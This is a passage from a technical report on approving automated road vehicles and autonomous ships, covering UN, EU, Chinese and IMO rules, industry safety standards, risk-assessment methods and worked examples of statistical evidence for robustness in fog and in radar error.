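Crash rates per mile are less useful for ships, because a ship can cross hundreds of miles of open ocean without making a decision. Collision risk arises mainly in encounters with other vessels, so voyage records for automated ships need to count those encounters. A ship that meets 16 vessels a day has about 5,800 encounters in a year. If none of them goes wrong, its failure rate per encounter is below about one in 1,900 at 95% confidence. But if 2% of the encounters happen in fog, there are only about 117 of those, and the failure rate in fog can only be shown to be below about one in 39.

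Human takeovers are hard to interpret. When an officer takes the helm, the computer might have been about to cause a collision, or it might have turned in time a few seconds later. A cautious officer will intervene more often than a relaxed one with the same software. Engineers can simulate how the encounter would have continued without the takeover, if they trust the simulator.

Outsiders can use a ship's AIS signals to check part of an operator's account. They can calculate passing distances and see whether the ship turned early and clearly enough to comply with the COLREGs. They need the ship's internal logs to find out whether the radar missed a small boat, or whether the computer or the officer ordered the turn. An announcement that a voyage ended without incident cannot replace those logs.

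## How road vehicles are approved

Vehicles have no operating records until they are on the road, so an authority deciding on approval before then has to rely on tests and the manufacturer's own analysis. In the European Union and Japan, a government authority examines each new type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it, which is called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. New international rules for automated driving have to work under both systems. They rely heavily on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

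### Two UN instruments, two start dates

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task while switched on. Their technical requirements are the same, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but the two regulations belong to separate treaties.

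The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. If one party approves a vehicle type, manufacturers can sell it in the others without further controls. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to the regulation. It fails if more than one-fifth of them object, which would take at least 13. Otherwise it enters into force when that period ends in late January 2027, except in countries that have objected or declined to apply it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave a start date about one month after the vote, which the treaty notice contradicts.

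The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The agreement does not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a vote in favour establishes the regulation immediately. Each country is then expected to begin adopting all or part of it into national law, or to explain in writing why it cannot. Manufacturers therefore have no common date from which they must comply.

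China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The United States has so far taken a voluntary approach. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on an update of its guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones.

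### What a manufacturer has to show

The Global Technical Regulation has four main requirements, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The manufacturer must run a safety management system; test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads; write a safety case; and monitor vehicles after release.

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from the first design to the last software update. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An auditor can check whether engineers investigate every missed pedestrian in the test logs, but the audit does not measure how often the car misses pedestrians.

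The draft guidance for the two instruments discusses performance in nominal, critical and failure situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). EU law already uses similar categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines them roughly as follows:

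- Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical interactions with other traffic.
- Critical scenarios involve very unlikely events or the system's own limitations, and lead to an emergency response. The examples include heavy rain and low sun that blinds a camera.
- Failure scenarios involve a component that stops working as intended.

The cause of a sensor problem therefore affects its category. Glare that hides a pedestrian from a camera counts as a critical scenario, while a broken camera chip counts as a failure scenario. The picture may be equally useless in both cases, but a hardware self-test would detect only the broken chip.

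The closest counterpart to robustness in the EU regulation is "operational safety", the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that occur when nothing is broken, such as missed detections, fog, shadows or foreseeable misuse. Manufacturers must also describe how the system stays safe under such disturbances. Its response, called a control strategy, may be to slow down, get help from a remote operator or stop.

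### Leaving the design domain

The operational design domain is the conditions in which the manufacturer has designed the system to work. It can exclude night driving, certain streets or thick fog. A narrower domain makes the safety case easier to write, but a car whose domain excludes thick fog still has to recognise it.

The car has to judge from noisy data whether it has left its domain. Suppose the domain requires visibility of at least 100 m, and the car estimates visibility as 110 m with a standard deviation of 20 m. If nothing else is known about the weather, there is a 31% chance that the car is already outside its domain. A car that stops whenever its estimate falls below 100 m will also sometimes stop needlessly, just as the automated ship sometimes turns when it should hold course.

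Under the EU regulation, the last resort is a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The UN documents call the state at the end of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition". A car standing in a traffic lane in fog may still be hit from behind. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE, an association of vehicle engineers, proposed guidance requiring every system that leaves its domain to aim to stop in a safe place and obey the traffic rules. In September 2026, the UK listed the definition of the mitigated risk condition, and a vehicle's duties after reaching it, among the open questions for the next phase of work.

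### Unreasonable compared with what

The EU regulation calls a risk unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This leaves room for interpretation. Suppose an automated car is half as risky as a human driver in clear weather but three times as risky in fog, and fog makes up 2% of its mileage. If human drivers are equally safe in both conditions, the car's overall risk is

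0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.55

times the human risk, so it passes on average. An authority that reads "comparable situations" as fog compared with fog would reject it.

The January 2026 draft of the Global Technical Regulation used a "competent and careful human driver" as its benchmark, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This benchmark is stricter than one based on the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because crash databases do not separate careful drivers from the rest.

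An annex to the 2022 EU regulation suggests a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. It is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. No authority could check directly before approval that a vehicle meets this rate. By the zero-failure bound, supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years to cover those hours.

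### Fixed rules for valet parking

The size of this example fleet comes from EU law, which limits each type of fully automated vehicle approved under its small-series scheme to 1,500 registrations a year. Approval covers passenger or goods transport in a predefined area, journeys along a predefined route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since March 2026, adds the technical rules needed to lift the limit for valet parking.

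These rules are much more specific than the general ones. The car may not exceed 30 km/h while parking itself, and it must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. Testers put an object in set places, for example behind a curve or within a metre of the point where a ramp reaches its full slope.

The ban on collisions has consequences for speed. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind a pillar 5 m ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². Its speed v, in metres per second, must satisfy

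0.5v + v²/8 ≤ 5,

so it can pass the pillar at no more than about 17 km/h. At 30 km/h it would need 13 m to stop. An absolute rule can therefore control behaviour that it never mentions.

The manufacturer specifies the size of the test object, which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a manufacturer chose a dummy the size of a ten-year-old, the tests would provide no evidence about toddlers, although the duty to avoid all collisions would still cover them. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios, so it could insist on a smaller dummy.

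One provision deals directly with sensor noise. If a temporary position error makes a car appear to leave its permitted area, the car may continue its trip once it confirms that it is still inside. The provision would not help with a constant offset in the measured position.

The table shows where the rules set a limit and where someone must use judgement. The UN figures come from a May 2026 proposal to amend the Global Technical Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. The responsible working party adopted a later revision of this proposal.

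| Subject | Number or absolute rule | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk (EU) | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, indicative only | Whether the risk is unreasonable |
| Speed in valet parking (EU) | At most 30 km/h | The lower limit that suits a particular car park |
| Collisions in valet parking (EU) | None | The size of the test object and the detailed pass criteria |
| Fallback (UN proposal) | A deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² | Which stopping place is safe enough |
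| Recorded images (UN proposal) | From 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after an event | What the images show about the cause |

A seven-second recording would have covered the whole sequence before the Tempe crash, but images alone would not have shown how the software's classifications changed. Investigators needed the car's internal data for that.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

Both sets of rules accept results from simulations, provided the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. The EU regulation considers five properties of a simulator:

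- capability: what it can model, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces measured data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits this vehicle and design domain

The last property matters most for robustness, because a simulator that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. A simulator that draws fog as an even grey layer, for example, could be useless for testing cameras. An engineer would have to compare its images, and the resulting detection distances, with measurements in real fog of several densities. The studies of the gap between simulated and real driving show why a simulator must match more than average behaviour.

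No general rule yet specifies how accurate a simulator must be. UN working groups are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they still have to resolve issues including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. Regulators could add the simulator's error to the pass mark. For example, if a car must stop before reaching a pedestrian and simulated stopping distances can be 2 m too short, the car would have to stop more than 2 m from the pedestrian in simulation to pass.

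### Reporting in service

Manufacturers still have obligations after approval, because vehicles will meet conditions that the tests did not cover. The EU regulation requires them to report data on how the system performs in use. The UN guidance includes reporting templates with thresholds for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance is not meant to create new obligations.

Serious crashes are rare, so regulators also want indicators of danger that occur more often. One is the time to collision, which is the distance to another vehicle or person divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In an October 2026 document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead had an area under the curve of 0.883, which means that a random crash was rated more dangerous than a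 random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The area under the curve for time to collision was 0.832.

These indicators can miss dangerous events if the car calculates them from its own perception. A car that fails to see a pedestrian in fog will record no time to collision for that pedestrian, so a near miss will look like an uneventful drive. Finding such cases requires an independent check, such as a second sensor, a roadside camera or people reviewing the images later.

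### Voluntary standards

Type-approval rules are law in the countries that apply them. Industry standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but manufacturers can use them to organise their evidence. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are especially relevant to robustness.

ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2022, covers hazards that occur when every component works as designed, while the older ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as fog that hides a pedestrian, and then improve the system or restrict its use. They also need evidence that few hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered. This is the hardest part because nobody can list the undiscovered scenarios.

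ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers the data used for training and testing, the properties required of a model, and the argument that the model is safe enough. An engineer working on a pedestrian detector would ask whether the data contain enough people in fog and whether the test images are independent of the training images. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard requires.

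UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, covers the whole safety case. It lists topics that the case must address and common mistakes to avoid, and it calls for an independent assessment. It also requires indicators that show during operation whether the assumptions in the case still hold. It sets no pass marks for driving performance, so two cars that conform to it could have different crash rates in fog.

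### A safety case for fog

Suppose a developer wants approval for a robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h in fog when visibility is at least 100 m. The developer claims that the car is no more likely than a careful human driver to hit a person standing in its lane. To support this, the developer argues that the car detects the person from at least 40 m away, can stop within that distance, and slows down or leaves the road if the fog thickens. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 31 m to stop from 50 km/h.

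The table gives invented results for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | If the car detects the person at 40 m and its distance error is at most 5 m, it stops about 4 m short | Assumes the detection, the error bound and enough grip on a wet road |
| Experiment | The car detects a dummy at 40 m in all 300 track runs in artificial fog | The miss rate could still be 1%, and real fog and real people vary more |
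| Simulation | A search finds a collision when the car enters a fog bank too fast. After a correction, 10,000 runs find none | The simulated fog may be unrealistic, and the search may have missed other failures |
| Operation | Test cars cover 100,000 miles in fog without a crash | The crash rate could still be 30 per million miles |

The proof's main assumption, that the car detects every person at 40 m, depends on the experiment, but 300 successful runs only support a detection rate above 99%. If someone stands in the lane once in every 1,000 miles of fog, a 1% miss rate could cause ten collisions per million miles. Human drivers in the comparison with Waymo had about four crashes of all kinds per million miles. To support a rate of no more than one collision per million miles, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without a miss.

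The operating record is also too short. Showing that the car's crash rate in fog is below the overall human rate would take about 740,000 miles in fog without a crash. Human drivers may crash more often in fog, in which case fewer miles would be enough to show that the car crashes less than they do in fog, but calculating how many would require mileage data for human driving in fog.

The track tests and simulations may share a weakness. If the engineers adjusted the simulated fog to match the artificial fog on the track, both could lack the glare of oncoming headlights in real fog, and all 10,000 simulated runs would have the same flaw. Recorded drives add some independent evidence, though experiments such as *Lost in Fog* also used artificial fog.

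A reviewer can accept part of the case. At 30 km/h the car needs only 13 m to stop, so it could detect the person much later and still avoid a collision. The authority could approve the car at that speed and require reports on every late detection, identified by checks that do not rely on the same sensors. It could also exclude fog from the approval, but the developer would still have to show that the car recognises fog in time.

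### Safety cases or pass/fail tests

The co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Supporters of this approach argue that driving involves too many situations for a fixed list of tests to cover. The European Commission says it requires documentation as well as tests because automated driving systems are complex. A published list also lets developers tune a car to the listed cases, and a test written for today's sensors may be irrelevant to the next design.

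The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), which represents the officials responsible for licensing and registration, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. But a performance-based requirement can still be a pass/fail test. For example, "Stop before a child-sized dummy in fog with 100 m visibility" specifies a result but not which sensor to use. Supporting performance-based requirements therefore does not necessarily mean wanting the pass mark left unspecified.

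The argument for fixed tests is that they make results easier to compare and leave less to the judgement of manufacturers and reviewers. The manufacturer writes the safety case and selects much of the evidence, and the reviewer may have less expertise and time. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient authority's approval would count in other countries. The UN guidance and a series of workshops are meant to make these judgements more consistent. China's representative welcomed the UN drafts but said that more work was needed and that the Chinese rules add more detailed provisions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA called the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

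Simple tests would have caught some past failures. A standard test with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would probably have exposed the flaw in Uber's software before the Tempe crash. A flooded road, like the one in Waymo's case, is another obvious test. Passing both would not show that a car is safe in general, because the same car could still fail in fog.

End-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, make the choice harder. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group examine them separately because their decisions are difficult to inspect, reproduce and explain after an accident. The fog argument above has a separate step for detecting a person, which such a network may not have. Without that step, the developer could not combine a proof about braking with an experiment on detection in the same way and would have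 to test the whole car, so the result would depend more on the choice of test cases.

The valet parking rules combine both approaches. They set a fixed list of scenarios, let the authority request additional tests and require a wider safety assessment. Applying the same combination to road driving would give every authority the same minimum standard for known hazards such as fog and glare. The safety case would have to cover conditions between and beyond those tested, because passing the tests provides no evidence about them.

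## How ships are approved

A merchant ship needs safety certificates from the country whose flag it flies. Most of the rules behind those certificates assume a crew on board. Classification societies set technical standards for ships and inspect them. In 2017 they reviewed their joint rules and found 191 that required a human presence, according to *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*, a position paper by their international association, IACS. Automated ships had to rely on experimental approvals and arrangements with individual flag states, according to *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026).

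The IMO adopted the first global safety code for autonomous ships at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, and its provisions use the word "should".

### Scope and timetable

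The code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and the onshore centres from which people may operate them. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships in non-commercial service, and the IMO has deferred deciding whether to include passenger ships. A flag state applies the code where it considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

The adopted text of the code applies to individual functions, so a ship with a full crew can fall under the code if a computer decides when to give way. The text does not use the four degrees of autonomy that Morgan writes the code covers.

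The IMO's safety committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the IMO's *Circular Letter No.5240* (2026), so it has not yet decided anything about the next phase. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that the committee is due to re-establish a working group at that meeting to design a period for gathering experience with the voluntary code. Under this plan, work on a binding version follows in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. The timetable has slipped before, as IACS reports that the IMO originally aimed to complete the voluntary code in 2025 and the binding one in 2028.

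### From concept to certificate

The approval process has five steps, which may overlap:

1. The company seeking approval writes a concept of operations, a preliminary design and a high-level risk assessment.
2. It then assesses the risks in detail, divides the tasks between people and software, lists deviations from existing rules and writes a test plan. The flag state reviews this preliminary design.
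3. The company tests the systems and the ship according to the plan.
4. The flag state compares the final design and the test reports with the agreed criteria. After an initial survey, the flag state or an organisation it recognises issues the certificate.
5. The ship enters service and undergoes regular surveys. If the systems or the original assumptions change, the company repeats the affected part of the risk assessment.

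The concept of operations is the basis for every step. It includes the operational envelope, which describes the conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely. The code's template suggests limits on wind, waves, visibility and traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. A narrower envelope requires less evidence, as a narrower design domain does for a car. But a ship at sea cannot pull over when traffic gets heavier, so the company also has to explain what happens when conditions reach the envelope's limits.

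The test plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing, and the system's reaction to faults. For an automated ship, these could include a radar offset, missing echoes or late position reports. The code does not specify how large these errors should be or how many tests the ship must pass. It recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale tests, but simulation "should not replace full-scale testing".

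A provisional certificate lets a ship begin operating before the full-scale tests are complete. The individual systems must have passed their tests, and the flag state must have accepted any simulation results. The certificate also limits where the ship may operate and for how long. For a ship that meets 16 vessels a day, 90 days without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about one in 480 encounters.

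The code also calls for an additional survey after major changes, which may include software updates that affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. An update to the radar's tracking filter could change the ship's decisions without any new hardware, so the flag state has to decide which updates count as major.

### Robustness without a metric

Section 9.3 covers robustness in one sentence, which calls for systems that can "operate effectively under adverse conditions" and mentions diverse maritime environments and operational challenges. Section 10.6 adds that software should be stable and resilient in varied circumstances, and that its robustness should be tested throughout its life.

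Neither section defines a set of perturbations, an outcome to observe or a pass mark. One company could submit a low flip rate in light rain, another could submit a proof for radar errors of up to 100 m, and both could claim to have met section 9.3.

Numerical criteria can be set at two other points in the process. The company and the flag state agree on the evaluation criteria, and by the end of the second step the design should be clear enough to set performance criteria that tests can verify. The two parties could choose a probability of meeting the specification or a minimum STL margin. This flexibility suits a code that covers ships as different as harbour feeders and ocean-going tankers, but it also allows two flag states to set different standards for the same ship.

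The chapter on navigation requires compliance with the COLREGs. The navigation system should keep monitoring its surroundings, predict how the situation will develop and act in good time. Its evasive action should not create another situation with an "intolerable risk", which the code defines as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. The chapter gives no passing distance, angle of turn or detection range.

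The provisions on records are more specific. The ship should store enough data to reconstruct its automated decisions, keep the data for at least 30 days and make it available to the flag state and accident investigators on request. Outside researchers would still depend on the operator or the authorities for access.

### When sensing degrades

The code distinguishes the operational envelope of the whole ship from the operational design domain of each system, so a radar can be outside its domain while the ship is still within its envelope. The table applies the code's terms to an invented case of heavy rain.

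| Condition | Meaning in the code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The ship is within its envelope | The radar detects vessels 10 km away |
| Degraded state | A system has left its design domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | The radar's range falls to 4 km, and the ship slows down |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a predefined state | The cameras fail too, so the ship stops in a safe area and alerts its operator |
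| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope but not in a fallback state | The software does not notice the lost range, and the ship keeps its speed |

Slowing down can recover some of the lost warning time. If the ship travels at 10 m/s towards a vessel approaching at 5 m/s, a radar range of 10 km gives it about 11 minutes before they meet. If the range drops to 4 km, it has 4.4 minutes at the same speed, or 6.7 minutes if it slows to 5 m/s. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the ship can turn and how many other vessels are near.

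A fallback response should be testable and defined in advance. It should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea while the ship returns to normal operation. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need several independent fallback states, because stopping might be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy channel. If a fallback state is not enough, the company's contingency plans apply.

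All of this depends on the ship detecting that something is wrong. The code calls for each automated system to be able to detect whether it is within its design domain, but does not specify how quickly or how reliably. It is easy to detect that a radar has stopped sending data, but much harder to detect a constant offset in its readings. Tests of this ability would need to measure the share of violations missed and the rate of false alarms, the same two figures used for the drone's altitude monitors.

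The code also relies on people as a safeguard. A human master, on board or on shore, remains responsible for the ship at all times. Operators should have ample time and information to understand the situation before they intervene, and they should be able to override the navigation system immediately. But an operator who waits for an alert has no reason to intervene when the software wrongly calculates that another vessel will pass at a safe distance.

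### Risk assessment without failure frequencies

The code's list of risk assessment methods includes the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which the classification society DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). *RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) explains that the tool does not need failure frequencies because it is mainly concerned with systematic failures, such as programming errors and incomplete specifications. The probability of these failures is hard to estimate because they are often present from the first day but remain hidden until particular circumstances occur.

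RBAT rates three other factors for each accident scenario: how often the ship is exposed to the dangerous conditions, how severe the worst outcome would be and how effective the safeguards are. An analysis of the ship's give-way decision might go as follows:

1. The analysts break the voyage down into phases, operations and functions until they reach a single action, deciding whether to give way. Software performs this action.
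2. They identify an unsafe condition. The ship holds its course even though another vessel will pass only 400 m away.
3. They look for causes, such as a radar offset that adds 100 m or more to the estimated distance.
4. They rate how often the ship meets vessels on such a course.
5. They rate the worst outcome without any safeguards, here a collision with several deaths.
6. They list the safeguards, check whether each would work in this case and rate their combined effectiveness.
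7. They combine the three ratings into a risk level and decide whether the ship needs further safeguards.

The sixth step is the most useful for robustness. RBAT counts a safeguard only if the original failure would not impair it. Suppose the ship's fallback is to slow down whenever the radar estimate falls below 300 m. The offset that caused the wrong decision would also delay the fallback, so RBAT would not count it. Comparing the radar estimate with the other vessel's AIS position would be a better safeguard, though it would not help with small boats without a transmitter.

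Supervision needs the same scrutiny. RBAT distinguishes active supervisors, who watch continuously, from passive ones, who respond to requests from the system. In this scenario the system makes no request, so only an active supervisor could notice that the other vessel's bearing is not changing.

RBAT can therefore reveal a missing safeguard even when the failure rate is unknown. It still needs an estimate of how often the dangerous conditions arise, and its effectiveness scale, from "low" to "extremely high", depends on judgement. A ship that misjudges one close encounter in 40 could receive the same risk level as one that misjudges one in 30,000. However, Kvinnesland and colleagues let analysts claim a lower probability of failure if they can make a credible argument for it. The results of statistical tests could be used in that argument.

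The analysts' assumptions also become safety requirements. If the analysts assume that nearby vessels transmit AIS signals, the ship's approval should not extend to waters full of small fishing boats, which may not transmit them.

### Goerlandt's criticism

Floris Goerlandt, who studies maritime risk at Dalhousie University in Canada, questioned whether the code's risk assessments would be valid. He made two criticisms of the September 2024 draft in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank.

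The first was that the draft called for suitable techniques but contained little discussion of which ones suit automated ships. Traditional methods, such as listing how each component can fail, treat an accident as a chain of events. Goerlandt argued that they miss problems arising from feedback between systems and from decisions by several organisations. He preferred methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how a control action can be unsafe even when no component has failed. According to research he cited, such methods identify more hazards.

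The final text partly addresses this. It calls for an analysis of systemic hazards, including those from unforeseen interactions, and names STPA and RBAT in a footnote. But the same footnote also lists general standards, and the code only calls for "appropriate" methods, so a company could still choose a traditional technique if the flag state agreed.

Goerlandt's second criticism was that the draft set no quality requirements for the assessments, apart from a tentative remark about relevant expertise. Different teams can find different hazards in the same system and rate the same hazard differently. A poor assessment could create false confidence in the ship's safety.

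The final code still relies mainly on expertise "as required by the Administration", meaning the flag state. The company must also justify the format of the results, and tests should verify that the safeguards work. These tests can expose a faulty safeguard but not a hazard that the team never listed. The code does not require a second team to repeat the analysis, or include a test of completeness, so this criticism remains largely unanswered. It also applies to RBAT, because two teams could rate the same safeguard differently.

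### What classification societies add

Flag states can authorise recognised organisations, typically classification societies, to survey ships and issue certificates on their behalf. The societies also have their own technical rules. The MASS Code refers to their joint requirements for computer-based systems and cybersecurity, which are more detailed than the Code's own principles.

According to Kvinnesland and colleagues, all classification societies require a concept of operations. DNV also requires an evaluation of whether the ship's fallback functions and other safeguards are sufficient. Norway's maritime authority requires the same evaluation and asks which systems must work for a fallback state to be available. A company would have to show that the ship in the example can still slow down or stop safely if the radar, the main computer or the link to shore fails.

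IACS, the classification societies' own association, sees the lack of specific hardware and software requirements as the main barrier to developing autonomous systems, because nobody can clearly define the tests without such requirements. The MASS Code does not fill this gap, since its section on robustness contains no requirement that an engineer could test directly. IACS is developing recommendations on risk assessment techniques and on communications. Those on risk assessment could address part of Goerlandt's criticism if they included a standard for judging the quality of an assessment.

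DNV both developed RBAT and assesses ships, so a flag state that wanted an independent opinion could ask another organisation to check the analysis. The code recommends considering reviews by the flag state and any third-party verifier during testing, but leaves open whether a third party is involved.

### Approving the give-way decision

Suppose the company claims that its ship always gives way when the COLREGs require it and the other vessel would pass within 500 m. The flag state first has to accept 500 m as a criterion. The table shows hypothetical evidence for the claim.

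| Evidence | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The ship turns for a vessel that would pass at 400 m if its estimate is less than 100 m too high | Whether the radar stays within this error |
| Search in simulation | The method of Torben and colleagues finds no violation over the chosen range of speeds and angles | Errors outside that range, and sudden changes between the tested cases |
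| Random simulation | 30,000 encounters without a failure, so the rate is below one in 10,000 | Whether the simulated traffic and radar errors are realistic |
| Full-scale tests | 30 staged encounters without a failure | The failure rate could still be almost 10% |

The full-scale tests are useful mainly for checking the real radar, computer and steering together, and for showing whether the ship moves as the simulator predicts.

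The result also depends on which radar errors the flag state asks the company to test. Suppose the other vessel would pass at 400 m and the ship uses the mean of four independent readings, each with the same 50 m random error as before. The ship fails to turn only if the mean is at least 100 m too high, which happens about once in 32,000 encounters. If the radar also has a constant offset of +60 m, the ship fails to turn about once in 18 encounters. Either test could count as evidence of robustness under section 9.3, but only the one that includes the offset would reveal the higher failure rate.

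The company could respond by having the ship turn whenever the estimated distance is below 600 m. With the same offset, the ship would then almost never fail to turn for a vessel passing at 400 m. Without the offset, it would turn for nearly every vessel passing at 540 m, which the original rule treated as safe. The company could defend these extra turns by citing Rule 7 of the COLREGs, which tells ships to assume a risk of collision when in doubt. The flag state would still have to check that the turns do not bring the ship too close to other traffic.

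The company proposes the criteria and produces most of the evidence. The flag state judges that evidence, often with help from a classification society. Remote operators should take part in validating the systems in realistic conditions. Other governments also have a say in their own waters. The IMO resolution that adopted the code urges them to facilitate the operation of automated ships if they are satisfied that the ships comply. It also refers to any additional safety measures that may be necessary.

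A ship's certificate ends when the ship changes its flag, and the new flag state should issue another only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. Under the 1958 agreement on road vehicles, by contrast, countries accept each other's approvals. A second review could catch a mistake in the first, but the company might also have to meet a different standard with the same test results.
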